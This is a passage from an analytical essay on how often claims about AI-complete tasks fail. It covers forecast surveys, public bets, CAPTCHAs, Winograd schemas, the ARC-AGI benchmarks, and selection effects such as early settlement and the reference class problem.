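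Some of the panel's error comes from the scoring method. Levermore rounded down, so a task given a 10 per cent chance within three years and 50 per cent within ten counted as 10 per cent. He also scored what laboratories had done, although the survey asked what they could do. This matters most for Angry Birds, a video game in which players knock down towers with a catapult. The panel was 90 per cent sure that machines would be able to beat the best human players by 2022. No machine had done so by then, probably because no leading laboratory had tried seriously.

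The blogger Scott Alexander graded the same forecasts separately in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023). He marked 11 tasks as done, Levermore's ten and the high-school history essay, and compared the dates with the years for which the panel had given even odds. Six forecasts were too early and six too late, as would be expected from an unbiased panel. For the essay the panel had said 2023, the year he thought a machine first did it. He called the accuracy "mind-boggling", then looked at a second panel's forecasts from 2022.

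### The list after ten years

The ten-year forecasts came due in 2026. The table applies the survey's wording to what machines had publicly done by October of that year. For the tasks that Levermore left open, these judgements are rougher than his. The third row lists the tasks on which careful scorers could disagree.

| Status in October 2026 | Tasks | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Done by February 2023, according to Levermore | Grouping pictures of unfamiliar objects; showing a filmed scene from a new angle; transcribing noisy speech; sorting long lists; simple Python programs; three kinds of question answering; explaining moves in games; poker | 10 |
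| Done since | History essay; translation as good as a fluent amateur's; Putnam competition; 5-kilometre race | 4 |
| Arguable | Recognising an object seen once; reading aloud like an actor; telephone banking; all Atari games; a randomly chosen computer game; publishable theorems; a Top 40 song; a fake song by a given artist; the laws of a virtual world; a newly found language from one bilingual text | 10 |
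| Not publicly shown | A new language from subtitled films; Go with a human amount of practice; StarCraft II from video; Angry Birds; half of Atari games after 20 minutes; laundry; any LEGO set; a best-selling novel | 8 |

The essay was the easiest to add. In a comment on the LessWrong edition of *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, Levermore wrote that he thought GPT-4 met the standard, though he left his score unchanged. Putnam was the biggest surprise, because respondents in 2016 had not expected AI to have an even chance of succeeding until 2051. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its mathematics model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam. A program from the start-up Axiom later solved all 12 problems on the December 2025 exam, some of them after the time limit.

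The running milestone came later than some had hoped, but still early. In April 2026 a humanoid robot made by the Chinese phone company Honor finished a half marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes 26 seconds, compared with a human record of about 57 minutes. At that pace it would cover 5 kilometres in just under 12 minutes, which is also faster than any person has run that distance. A strict reader could object that the robot did not race the fastest runners over 5 kilometres.

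Whether several other tasks count as done depends on how literally a scorer reads them. The survey asked for a song "good enough" to reach the Top 40. In November 2025 "Walk My Walk", a song credited to the AI-generated act Breaking Rust, led a Billboard chart of paid country downloads. That is a far smaller achievement than reaching the main Top 40, but fame and marketing, as well as quality, decide which songs get there. DeepMind's Agent57 beat the usual human benchmark on all 57 standard Atari games in 2020, yet Levermore did not count the Atari task as done. DeepMind's AlphaStar outranked 99.8 per cent of StarCraft II players in 2019, but it did not beat the very best and did not play from video. Robots have folded laundry in many demonstrations, but usually much more slowly than a shop employee would.

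On the strict count, machines have done 14 of the 32 tasks in ten years, or 44 per cent. If we include all the arguable ones, they have done 24, or 75 per cent. The half of the panel that gave probabilities for ten years expected about 13, the sum of its 32 median answers. That total is close to the strict count, but on the same count the forecasts for individual tasks have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than giving every task 50 per cent. If the arguable tasks count as done, the score is 0.37. The panel gave Angry Birds 90 per cent and Putnam 5 per cent.

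The half of the panel that gave years did worse. It gave nine tasks at least a 90 per cent chance of being done within ten years. Machines have clearly done four of them, telephone banking is arguable, and the other four have not been publicly shown. Critics could start with these nine to measure how often confident experts are wrong about what machines will soon do, because the panel named them before anyone knew the outcome.

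Language models did at least eight of the 14 tasks, including the essay, the Putnam problems, translation, Python and the three kinds of question answering. They did nine if we include sorting lists, which Alexander seems to credit to ChatGPT. Purpose-built systems did the other five or six. If people had claimed that all 32 tasks were AI-complete, narrow machines would have refuted between 16 and 19 per cent of the claims, or 44 per cent if language models count as narrow. The language models' successes are also closer to one piece of evidence than to eight separate ones.

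### How the list was chosen

Nobody in 2016 claimed that the survey's 32 tasks needed general intelligence, and its designers avoided tasks that seemed to need it. In March of that year, Grace (2016) asked readers for concrete tasks that AI could not yet do. She wanted tasks close to "narrowish AI projects" because researchers would find them easier to think about. Winning a 5-kilometre race on two legs was suitable, but winning an interpretive dance contest was less suitable because it "would require a broader mixture of skills".

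AI Impacts' *Concrete AI tasks for forecasting* (2016) describes its finished list as "relatively well specified". Choosing well-specified tasks is sensible for a forecasting survey, but it comes close to excluding the tasks that people call AI-complete, since a task is AI-complete when it cannot be separated from the rest of what people do. The list therefore leaves out the claims that are hardest to score.

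The rule kept out four tasks that readers had suggested, which were cooking from a menu chosen at random from the world's cuisines, giving talk therapy to someone with mild depression, calming an angry customer, and judging when a white lie is acceptable. The final list does include three other suggestions, which were writing a best-selling novel, working out the laws of physics, and reading aloud well enough to pass for an actor. One reader remarked that understanding natural language is AI-complete but might be a lot easier within a narrow subject. Many tasks on the list were therefore ones where narrow methods had the best chance.

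Another reader noted that separate systems might do each task long before one system could do them all, and suggested asking when a single architecture could do several together. The survey asked about each task alone. A poker program, an image classifier and a running robot each remove a task from the list without bringing any machine closer to doing all three.

Grace also asked for tasks that ranged from nearly done to very hard. The share that AI achieves in ten years depends on that mixture, just as the hit rate of the State of AI Report's predictions depends on how bold they are. The 2026 rate would have been lower with ten more tasks like laundry and higher with ten more like question answering. The figures of 44 and 75 per cent are therefore rates for this list, not base rates for AI-completeness claims.

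A few tasks are closer to what AI-completeness claims are about. The survey also asked when machines would have "high-level machine intelligence", the ability to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents who gave years put an even chance of that at 40 years. They gave 50 years for routinely proving publishable theorems, 35 for the Putnam competition and 30 for a best-selling novel. A machine that can do every task can also prove theorems, so the 50-year estimate is inconsistent with the 40-year one. Still, it suggests that researchers thought mathematics was roughly as hard as all tasks put together.

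Of those three tasks, machines have done the Putnam and may be doing the theorems, depending on how mathematicians judge the manuscripts that OpenAI published in October 2026. Whether machines can write the novel is unresolved. Three tasks are a small sample, and the respondents gave dates, not the tasks' requirements. Still, the researchers were wrong by 25 years about the Putnam, which they had placed almost as far away as general intelligence, and machines did it although none can do every task.

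### What later panels expected

Researchers have since answered the same questions several times. According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), 296 researchers surveyed in 2019 expected many of the milestones sooner than the 2016 panel had. In the summer of 2022, Grace and her colleagues surveyed another panel of 738 people, who gave later dates.

Alexander compared the second panel's answers with events up to June 2023. Nine tasks had been done earlier than the panel expected and none on time or later. The panel had given eight of the nine less than a 10 per cent chance of being done so early. When he graded the first panel, he marked filming a scene from a new angle and transcribing speech as done, but his table for the second panel leaves both open. Including them would bring the count of early tasks to 11.

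Some of these milestones had already been met when the 2022 panel made its predictions. The program Pluribus beat professional poker players in 2019, and the judges agreed that this met the poker milestone, but the panel did not expect it to be met until 2027. ChatGPT did five of the tasks three months after the survey closed, but the panel had predicted they would take four, five, five, nine and ten years. The correlation between the order in which the panel expected tasks to be done and the actual order was only 0.1 to 0.2.

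Alexander suspects that respondents choose a number of years that sounds reasonable, whatever year they are asked. Someone who thinks a problem is hard but not hopeless might say six years in 2016 and again in 2022. If a machine does the task in 2023, the first answer is one year off and the second is five. He found that the typical predicted date moved about three years later in the six years between the surveys, half the shift that would occur if respondents always gave the same number of years. If he is right, the 2016 panel's good score at five and a half years was partly luck, and a tally based on it should carry less weight than the score implies.

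The largest panel, 2,778 researchers from six publication venues, answered in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that forecasts had moved earlier since 2022 for 21 of the 32 tasks and later for 11. The average task moved one year earlier. If respondents had given the same number of years until each task as the 2022 panel, the dates would have moved about a year later. Of the 18 tasks compared with 2016, however, 15 had moved later and three earlier. Respondents also judged seven new tasks, and gave 33 of the 39 at least an even chance within ten years.

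The survey designers kept all 32 original tasks, whether or not they believed machines had already done them. The list is useful because it is fixed, but keeping every task makes the answers harder to interpret. A respondent who gives a date for a task that a machine did years ago may have missed the news, may apply a stricter standard, or may assume the question is about something harder. An average of such answers measures what researchers believe about the field as much as how hard its tasks are.

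The fourth round surveyed 1,580 respondents in December 2024, and its results came out in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian newspaper article about the survey, gives 2042 as the even-chance date for high-level machine intelligence. That date was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. When asked instead when machines could do every occupation, which is nearly the same event, the 2024 respondents said 2098, 56 years later. Wording alone produced this gap, so it is risky to read any one of these dates as an opinion about what a task requires.

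### Two bets

A bet also penalises being wrong and usually has an agreed judge. In December 2024 Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, and Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, agreed on ten tasks and a deadline of the end of 2027. If AI can do eight of them by then, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If it can do fewer, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. On the money alone, Brundage would need to be about 91 per cent sure that AI will do eight of the tasks for the bet to favour him, although people who bet for charity may not reason that way.

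The tasks fall into groups of different difficulty:

- Follow a new film, or a new novel, and answer questions about its plot and characters, as an ordinary viewer or reader could.
- Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
- Write short biographies, and legal briefs, without inventing facts or cases.
- Write more than 10,000 lines of code without bugs, from a description in ordinary language.
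- Turn any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.
- Write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, write screenplays worthy of an Oscar, and make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, all with little or no human help.

Brundage can miss two tasks, so he needs at least one of the three prize-level tasks even if machines do the other seven. Those three are also the hardest to score. Nobel committees often take decades to reward a discovery, so it could be a long time before anyone is sure that a discovery made in 2027 deserved the prize. Marcus and Brundage may agree that a machine has done some of the ordinary tasks but disagree about whether a short novel would interest a Pulitzer jury.

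In 2022, Marcus offered to bet Elon Musk about general intelligence, using an earlier set of five tasks. One was to work as a cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. Musk did not take up the offer. The 2024 list has no physical tasks. That suits a bet about language models, but the laundry and LEGO tasks in the 2016 survey suggest that the list leaves out the area where machines have done worst.

Brundage had already scored his own forecasts in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (Brundage, 2018), giving himself a Brier score of 0.22, "slightly better than chance but not great". He did best where he could extrapolate from numbers, and worse where he relied on a few optimistic experts or on how fashionable a subject seemed. Both lessons apply to the 2027 list, where almost nothing can be extrapolated from numbers.

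In the older bet, made in 2002, Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor each put up $10,000 on whether a computer will pass the Turing Test by 2029. The money goes to a charity that the winner chooses. Their test is much harder than those used in most demonstrations. Three judges each interview the computer and three people, spending two hours with each. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and the judges must also rank it as at least as human as two of the three people.

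In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, reported that after five-minute conversations, people picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over a real person as the human 73 per cent of the time when it was instructed to play a character. This result does not meet the terms of Kapor and Kurzweil's bet, which give a judge two hours, enough time to return to an earlier answer, set a long puzzle or wait for a mistake. Neither this bet nor the one over the ten tasks has a declared winner, as far as is publicly known.

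People bet only on questions they disagree about, so bets, like volunteered claims, mostly concern tasks near the edge of what machines can do. A complete list of bets about AI would provide the total needed to calculate how often predictions were right, but that rate would mostly reflect tasks near the edge.

The two bets also depend only on whether a machine can do something, whatever kind of machine that requires. If Kurzweil wins with a system that most people call general, his win won't refute the claim that conversation is AI-complete.

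### Early settlement

Someone who bets that a machine will pass a test by a deadline can win early, but whoever bets against it has to wait for the deadline. If a machine passes the Turing Test in 2027, Kurzweil wins that day, whereas Kapor can't win until the end of 2029. Counting settled bets before their deadlines will therefore overstate how often people who bet on the machine win.

Suppose people make 20 bets a year, each with a five-year deadline, and machines will succeed in half of them, at an even pace. After five years, the bets would stand as follows.

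| Bets made at the start of | Years run | Settled "yes" | Settled "no" | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Year 2 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 12 |
| Year 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 14 |
| Year 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 16 |
| Year 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| All | | 30 | 10 | 60 |

Machines won 30 of the 40 settled bets, or 75 per cent, but they will eventually win only half of all 100. Dividing their 30 wins by all the bets gives 30 per cent, which is too low because most of the open bets still have time to run. The only fair sample is the 20 bets in the first row, whose deadline has passed, and it gives the right answer of 50 per cent. A scorer has to discard the open bets and the early wins among the younger bets, which feels wasteful because some of those wins are the most impressive.

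The same effect partly explains why Alexander found that nine of the 2022 panel's 32 tasks had been done early and none were late. The panel's earliest even-chance date for any task was 2024, and he graded the forecasts in June 2023, when no task could yet be late. The panel can still be faulted for thinking such early successes so unlikely, and for giving future dates to tasks machines had already done. His comparison for the 2016 panel is fairer, because several of its dates had passed and he could count the overdue tasks.

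The ten tasks show the selection effect on a small scale. Brundage can count a task as soon as a machine does it, but Marcus can't count one as failed until the deadline, because a machine that fails in 2026 may succeed in 2027. Newspapers and scorecards that follow the bet will therefore report a number that can only go up. A count of six in late 2027 will look like near success, but if the final count is six, Brundage loses and owes $20,000.

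## Tests built to require general ability

A bet settles only whether a machine can do something. Some researchers have built tests to show what kind of machine it is. They wrote down beforehand what a pass would mean, so readers can compare their claims with what happened when machines passed.

### CAPTCHAs

*CAPTCHA* (von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, 2003) describes a program that generates and grades tests that most people could pass but programs of the time couldn't. Yahoo was already using such a test, which required anyone who wanted a free email account to type a distorted word and stopped programs from opening thousands of accounts a minute. The paper claims that any program that often passes such a test "can be used to solve an unsolved Artificial Intelligence (AI) problem".

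"CAPTCHA: Using Hard AI Problems for Security" borrows its reasoning from cryptography. Cryptographers can't prove that nobody will ever factor huge numbers quickly, but they can prove that anyone who breaks a certain code could also factor them. Likewise, the designer of a CAPTCHA picks an unsolved problem, such as recovering a word from a distorted image, and shows how to turn any program that passes the test into one that solves the problem. The paper adds that nobody could prove that every program will fail the test, because the human brain is a program that passes it.

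The inventors of CAPTCHAs made a claim about one problem at a time. Breaking a CAPTCHA therefore refutes no AI-completeness claim, and CAPTCHAs do not belong on lists of tasks wrongly thought to need general intelligence. The inventors' claim also turned out to be roughly right. In 2003 Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik, of the University of California, Berkeley, wrote a program that correctly read 92 per cent of words of the kind Yahoo used. In 2014 Google researchers reported 99.8 per cent accuracy on the hardest distorted text in reCAPTCHA, Google's own version, using a neural network designed to read house numbers in street photographs. Von Ahn and colleagues had called their scheme a "win-win situation", in which either the test keeps working or somebody solves a useful problem.

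### Winograd schemas

Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern argued in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012) that CAPTCHAs were too narrow to test intelligence. They imagined a program that could read distorted digits as well as people do after learning from an enormous collection of them, and thought that nobody could draw a general conclusion from its success. Two years later, Google's network was such a program.

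"The Winograd Schema Challenge" proposes a test meant to require understanding. One example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", followed by the question of what is too big. Replacing "big" with "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. Each question uses one sentence from such a pair, chosen at random, so a rule like "choose the noun nearest the pronoun" is right half the time on average. The test is also meant to exclude sentences that word associations would give away. The paper rejects one about a racing car and a school bus, because "fast" goes with racing cars regardless of the rest of the sentence.

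Their strongest claim, which is close to an AI-completeness claim, was that anything that answers a series of these questions correctly is, with very high probability, "thinking in the full-bodied sense we usually reserve for people". They preferred a weaker claim, that it is "engaging in behaviour that we would say shows thinking in people". No machine could refute the weaker claim, because it describes how people see the behaviour and leaves open what produced it. They also expected that a successful program would need common sense about space, time, emotions and much else, though they allowed that a statistical method might work.

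For several years, programs did little better than guessing on Winograd schemas. Six programs entered the only competition, in 2016, and the best scored 58 per cent on 60 questions. According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), a program reached 57.1 per cent on the standard collection in 2018. Programs based on language models reached 72.5 per cent in May 2019 and 90.1 per cent that November. People scored about 95 per cent.

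*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* is unusual because two of the test's three authors, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, helped to write it. They had assumed both that a program that solved the schemas would have a reasonable amount of common sense and that it could act intelligently in Turing's sense. With Vid Kocijan and others, they conclude that "both turned out to be false".

The strong claim is among the most clearly refuted on record, since the researchers who made it gave it up and nobody thinks the programs of 2019 had general intelligence. A defender could still object that the claim covered only well-made schemas, so the test was never run properly. Researchers found that simple word associations gave away the answers to 37 of 273 sentences, or 13.6 per cent, and the accuracy of existing models dropped significantly when others tightened the scoring and removed leaks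 from the training data. But the other 86 per cent of the sentences could not have been so easy to guess, and a score of 90 per cent has to include most of them.

Several people had warned Davis and his colleagues. In February 2011 Douglas Hofstadter, whose own claim about chess had failed, emailed Davis that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" without solving the problem of understanding. Another researcher, Ed Hovy, thought that a smart graduate student could solve it with the right resources. Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the program that scored 72.5 per cent. These critics were right that this test could be passed without understanding, but none of them was claiming that understanding language is easy.

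### The ARC series

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system picks up new skills, so every puzzle is different and memory is little help. The best program in a 2020 contest solved about 20 per cent of the puzzles.

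The ARC Prize Foundation writes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the test series Chollet started aims to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and human-level general intelligence. It calls this gap "definitionally a moving target", so it makes a new version as machines catch up. The first version lasted until late 2024, when OpenAI's o3 solved about three quarters of the puzzles within the contest's cost limit. The foundation points out that language models without a step-by-step reasoning stage still do badly on it, so the test detected a real change in what machines could do.

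The puzzles in the second version, released in March 2025, take people about five minutes on average, compared with 30 seconds for the first. Leading models' scores rose from 3.0 per cent in May 2025 to 92.5 per cent in July 2026. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports some scores from between these dates. The winner of the 2025 contest reached 24 per cent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached 37.6 per cent at $2.20 a puzzle, and the company Poetiq reached 54 per cent at $30 a puzzle by having Google's Gemini 3 Pro revise its answers repeatedly.

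The foundation suspects that some of this progress came from training on similar puzzles, by accident or on purpose. Its best evidence is that a Gemini model, given grids of plain numbers, referred in its reasoning to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". ARC assigns those colours to those numbers, but the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor colours. This shows that the model's training included ARC material, but not how much that helped.

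The third version consists of small computer games without instructions. A player has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal. Moves are counted as well as wins, and the score for a level is

(moves by the typical successful person / moves by the machine)²

with a small bonus at most for beating people. A machine that needs twice as many moves gets 25 per cent, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1 per cent. Later levels also carry more weight, so a machine that matched people on the first of five levels, and then got stuck, would score about 7 per cent. When the games came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50 per cent, which means it was failing almost everywhere. Two later models did no better, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

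Scores then rose quickly, partly because of the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored about three times as high when it could keep its earlier reasoning and compress long conversations. On one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels with OpenAI's.

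In September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the Standard harness, where a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9 per cent on another harness with OpenAI's own memory features. Many news reports compared the 99.9 with the 7.8 per cent that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored on the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that TNW printed that comparison too, and that the fair one is 62.7 against 7.8. More capable models have come out since, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, so 62.7 per cent may no longer be the record.

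ARC Prize warned at the launch that a full score would not prove that a system was AGI, and it later wrote of Astra that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It noted that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. It holds that a future AGI should be able to solve the games, so a machine that fails them is not AGI. An AI-completeness claim is the converse, that a machine that succeeds at the task has general intelligence. Astra's score therefore doesn't contradict anything ARC Prize said about general intelligence. If Astra is not AGI, however, its score would disprove any claim by others that only AGI could win these games.

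ARC Prize had expected machines to keep needing many more moves than people even after they learned to win, but Astra, with OpenAI's memory features, used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. This measure of efficiency does not include cost. The Standard run cost about $26,000, or roughly $475 for each of the 55 games, while a human tester cost about $13 a game before bonuses.

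### How a task becomes a test

All three groups wanted tasks that people find easy and machines can't yet do. Von Ahn and colleagues included both conditions in their definition of a CAPTCHA. Levesque and colleagues listed the difficulty of their schemas among the strengths of the challenge, describing it as "far beyond the current state of the art". *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives "easy for humans, hard for AI" as the rule for every version of ARC.

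ARC Prize says that people can solve 100 per cent of the ARC-AGI-3 games, but it included only games that people had already finished in testing. Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished every level. Testers tried 414 candidates, and the finished benchmark has 135. Although these games are described as "easy for humans", a typical person would probably fail some of them.

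Looking for tasks that machines can't do also turns up tasks that they fail for incidental reasons. A model may lose a game because it can't work out the rules, or because the harness discards what it learned ten moves earlier. A test maker who looks for the lowest scores will tend to choose tasks with both problems. Engineers can fix the second problem in weeks, as OpenAI did by changing two settings, so the first big improvement on a new test may be weak evidence about whether the task needs general intelligence.

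Test makers also need answers that are easy to grade. Von Ahn and colleagues required an automated way to generate problems together with their solutions, and Levesque and colleagues wanted a test that needed no expert judges. Davis and his co-authors did not ask programs to explain their answers, because nobody had a clear way to mark the explanations. Kocijan and colleagues think leaving out explanations may have hastened the defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge, but they suspect that explanations would have been hard to mark.

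Automatic grading makes a task easier for machines to learn. The ARC Prize Foundation describes how a developer could ask a model to invent millions of ARC-like puzzles, check its solutions by program, train it on the reasoning that worked, and repeat the process. This method needs a way to tell right answers from wrong ones, which automatically graded tests already have. No program can do the same for comforting a grieving friend or running a school, and a robot can't practise folding laundry millions of times in an afternoon. The tasks best suited to testing are therefore also among the easiest to train for, so a record made up of benchmarks will overstate how often AI-completeness claims fail.

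In the same 2003 paper, von Ahn and colleagues wrote that "most AI problems that have been precisely stated and publicized have eventually been solved", and gave chess as an example. This is an early form of the argument from the record, but they restricted it to precisely stated problems and added that stating a problem precisely can speed up its solution. Even if they were right about such problems, it would not follow that most vaguely stated problems will be solved.

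Replacing each beaten test with a harder one distorts the count further. Suppose one kind of puzzle has gone through ten versions, nine of them beaten, while nine other tasks have one unbeaten test each. Machines have beaten 9 of the 19 tests, or 47 per cent, but have made progress on only one task in ten. If a test maker releases a new version whenever machines master the last, the share beaten in that series will climb towards 100 per cent, regardless of how much the tests have to do with general intelligence. A scorer could avoid this by counting the ARC series as one test.

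### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it was comparatively easy to make computers play checkers like an adult, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Others have generalised this into Moravec's paradox, the idea that what is hard for people is easy for machines and vice versa. The paradox seems to explain why people expected chess to need general intelligence and were surprised by how hard it was to make a robot walk.

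Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026) that nobody has ever tested the paradox. A test would need a sample of all tasks and a measure of how hard each is for people and for machines. He divides tasks into four groups and thinks AI researchers talk about only two of them. Nobody is excited that a program can measure the brightness of an image or play tic-tac-toe, which are easy for both people and machines. Few serious researchers spend years on tasks that defeat both, such as reading undeciphered scripts. The other two groups are tasks like football, which are easy for people and hard for machines, and tasks like searching the web, which are hard for people and easy for machines. If people look only at those two groups, it will seem that the harder a task is for people, the easier it is for machines.

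To illustrate how strong the effect could be, suppose there are 1,000 tasks, and researchers discuss every task in the two interesting groups but only 5 per cent of the rest.

| | All tasks | Tasks researchers discuss |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people, easy for machines | 400 | 20 |
| Easy for people, hard for machines | 100 | 100 |
| Hard for people, easy for machines | 100 | 100 |
| Hard for people, hard for machines | 400 | 20 |
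| Correlation between the two kinds of difficulty | +0.60 | −0.67 |

A correlation of +1 would mean that people and machines always find the same tasks hard, and −1 that the tasks hardest for people are the easiest for machines. Across all 1,000 tasks, those that are harder for people are usually harder for machines too, but the tasks researchers discuss show the opposite pattern.

Narayanan hasn't measured the real groups either. His argument shows that the paradox could be a product of attention, but not that it is one, so it doesn't support his claim that the paradox has no predictive power. Like Roitblat, he attributes programs' success at chess to its complete rules, and he adds that a program can check its results immediately. If he is right, programs should pass automatically graded tests early for the same reason.

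If tasks are grouped by whether they are easy or hard for people and for machines, ARC's rule selects one of the four groups, tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines. Most AI-completeness claims are also about tasks in this group, including the Jargon File's two examples, seeing and using language as well as a human. But tasks that nobody argues about, such as understanding a joke about a neighbour's dog, are neither claimed to be AI-complete nor made into tests.

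Tasks also move between groups. Narayanan recalls that researchers used computer vision to illustrate Moravec's paradox until neural networks became much better at recognising objects around 2012. Object recognition was then easy for both people and machines, so it became a poor example of the paradox and could be added to lists of tasks that AI had solved.

### How long tests last

The Winograd challenge lasted about eight years, the first ARC about five, and the second about 16 months. The times seem to be shrinking, and other comparisons show the same trend. In a 2021 paper on the testing platform Dynabench, Douwe Kiela and colleagues noted that machines took about 18 years to match people on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, six on the ImageNet photographs, and about one on GLUE, a set of language tasks from 2018.

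Some of that speed-up comes from how such lists are made. A test launched in 2018 could appear on a 2021 list of beaten tests only if it was beaten within three years, whereas MNIST had more than two decades to qualify. If half of all tests were always beaten after one year and the other half after 18, the 2021 list would include both kinds from the 1990s but only the one-year kind from 2018. Progress would seem to have accelerated even though the pace was constant.

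A better design starts from all the tests launched, including those that nobody beat. Simon Ott and colleagues came closest to this in a 2022 study in *Nature Communications*, which traced the best scores over time on 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing. Scores on many benchmarks quickly approached the maximum, but many other benchmarks never came into wide use, and progress on some tasks came in sudden bursts. The unused benchmarks matter for estimating a base rate because an unbeaten test may be very hard or may never have been tried, and a curve of best scores can look flat in both cases. Ott and colleagues also measured how close scores came to the top of each scale, which is not the same as matching people, and they did not examine whether the winning systems were narrow.

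### Tests that leave the record

Some tests are discontinued before it is clear whether programs can pass them. The Winograd competition was held only once, in 2016, when the best program scored 58 per cent. A list of competition results would show the test as unbeaten, although programs solved most of the published schemas three years later.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from real software projects. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. It found that at least 59.4 per cent of them, about 82 problems or 16 per cent of the full set, had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and said that the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, rated it "Flawed" in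 September. The faulty checks lowered models' scores, while the leaked problems raised them. Because OpenAI examined only problems that models often failed, it was unlikely to find checks that accepted bad code.

Treating withdrawn tests as censored in a survival curve assumes that they were as likely to be beaten as the rest, which is doubtful here. People look hardest for faults in a test when models have solved most of it and the remaining failures seem odd, so many withdrawn tests were probably about to be beaten. A scorer can at least report a range. Suppose that of 20 tests introduced at the same time, machines have beaten eight, four have been withdrawn and eight remain unbeaten. The share beaten is 40 per cent if the withdrawn tests count as unbeaten, 60 per cent if they count as beaten, and 50 per cent if the scorer leaves them out.

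### Failures that outlive the systems

Most of these effects make machines look more successful than they are, or make claims about them look wrong more often than they are. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) describes an effect that makes machines look less successful than they are. Samuel Bowman, a language researcher at New York University, found that his colleagues often cited old failures as if they applied to current systems.

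His main example is a 2017 experiment by Robin Jia and Percy Liang, who added misleading sentences to passages in a reading test. People still answered correctly, but the best program's score fell from 81 to 39 out of 100. The result was sound, but later papers cited it as a limitation of "current deep learning systems". By 2019 a newer program scored 69 on the same altered passages, cutting the error rate by about half.

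Bowman also randomly sampled ten papers on the weaknesses of language models from a 2021 conference. None studied a model released after the summer of 2019, and the median gap between a model's release and the analysis was nearly three years. The delay is often reasonable, because careful analysis takes time, but it means that readers will find the successes of new systems reported next to the failures of old ones. On one set of Winograd sentences, BERT, a 2018 model that many of these papers studied, scored slightly below chance, while the newer DeBERTa scored 96 per cent.

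He also warns about tests built from a particular model's mistakes. If the writers keep only questions that the model gets wrong, it will score zero however good it is, and similar models may too. Because people also disagree about some questions, a writer could even build a set on which a careful person scored zero. ARC is less extreme, since its makers check that people can solve it and do not build it from one model's mistakes. But it too starts with tasks chosen because machines fail them, so a low first score partly reflects that selection.

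A task can stay on the list of open claims after AI systems have succeeded at it, because people still cite old failures. *ARC-AGI-3*, dated April 2026, correctly reported that the leading systems scored below 1 per cent. By October that figure was more than 60 points too low, so anyone who quoted it then, without its date, as evidence that machines can't learn an unfamiliar game would have been wrong. With the three-year delay that Bowman found, papers analysing the models of early 2026 would still be coming out in 2029.

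## What a fair reference class of claims would contain

Test makers choose tasks that machines fail at, survey designers choose tasks they can define, and people remember the claims that turned out wrong, so each kind of record gives a different error rate. Choosing a fair rate for a new claim requires first deciding which past claims are comparable to it.

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. It arises when we can classify an event in several ways and its probability depends on which we choose (Hájek, 2007, *The reference class problem is your problem too*). People usually see it as a problem for frequentists, who define a probability as the share of cases in a class that turn out a given way. Hájek argues that other interpretations have their own versions, including the subjectivist one, which treats a probability as a person's degree of belief. If he is right, a critic who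 gives up counting cases and relies on feeling 80 per cent sure that a claim is false still faces the problem.

Even good records can leave it unclear which reference class to use. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) reports that, after adjusting for inflation, transport projects exceeded their forecast costs by an average of 44.7 per cent for rail, 33.8 per cent for bridges and tunnels, and 20.4 per cent for roads. A railway tunnel is both a rail project and a tunnel, so its planners could reasonably add either 45 or 34 per cent to their budget.

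*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for people who make many predictions at once, although they can't solve it for a single case. A forecaster with thousands of finished projects can check which way of sorting them would have predicted their costs best. Nobody can do the same for AI-completeness claims, because there are no undisputed examples of true ones.

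### How forecasters use past cases

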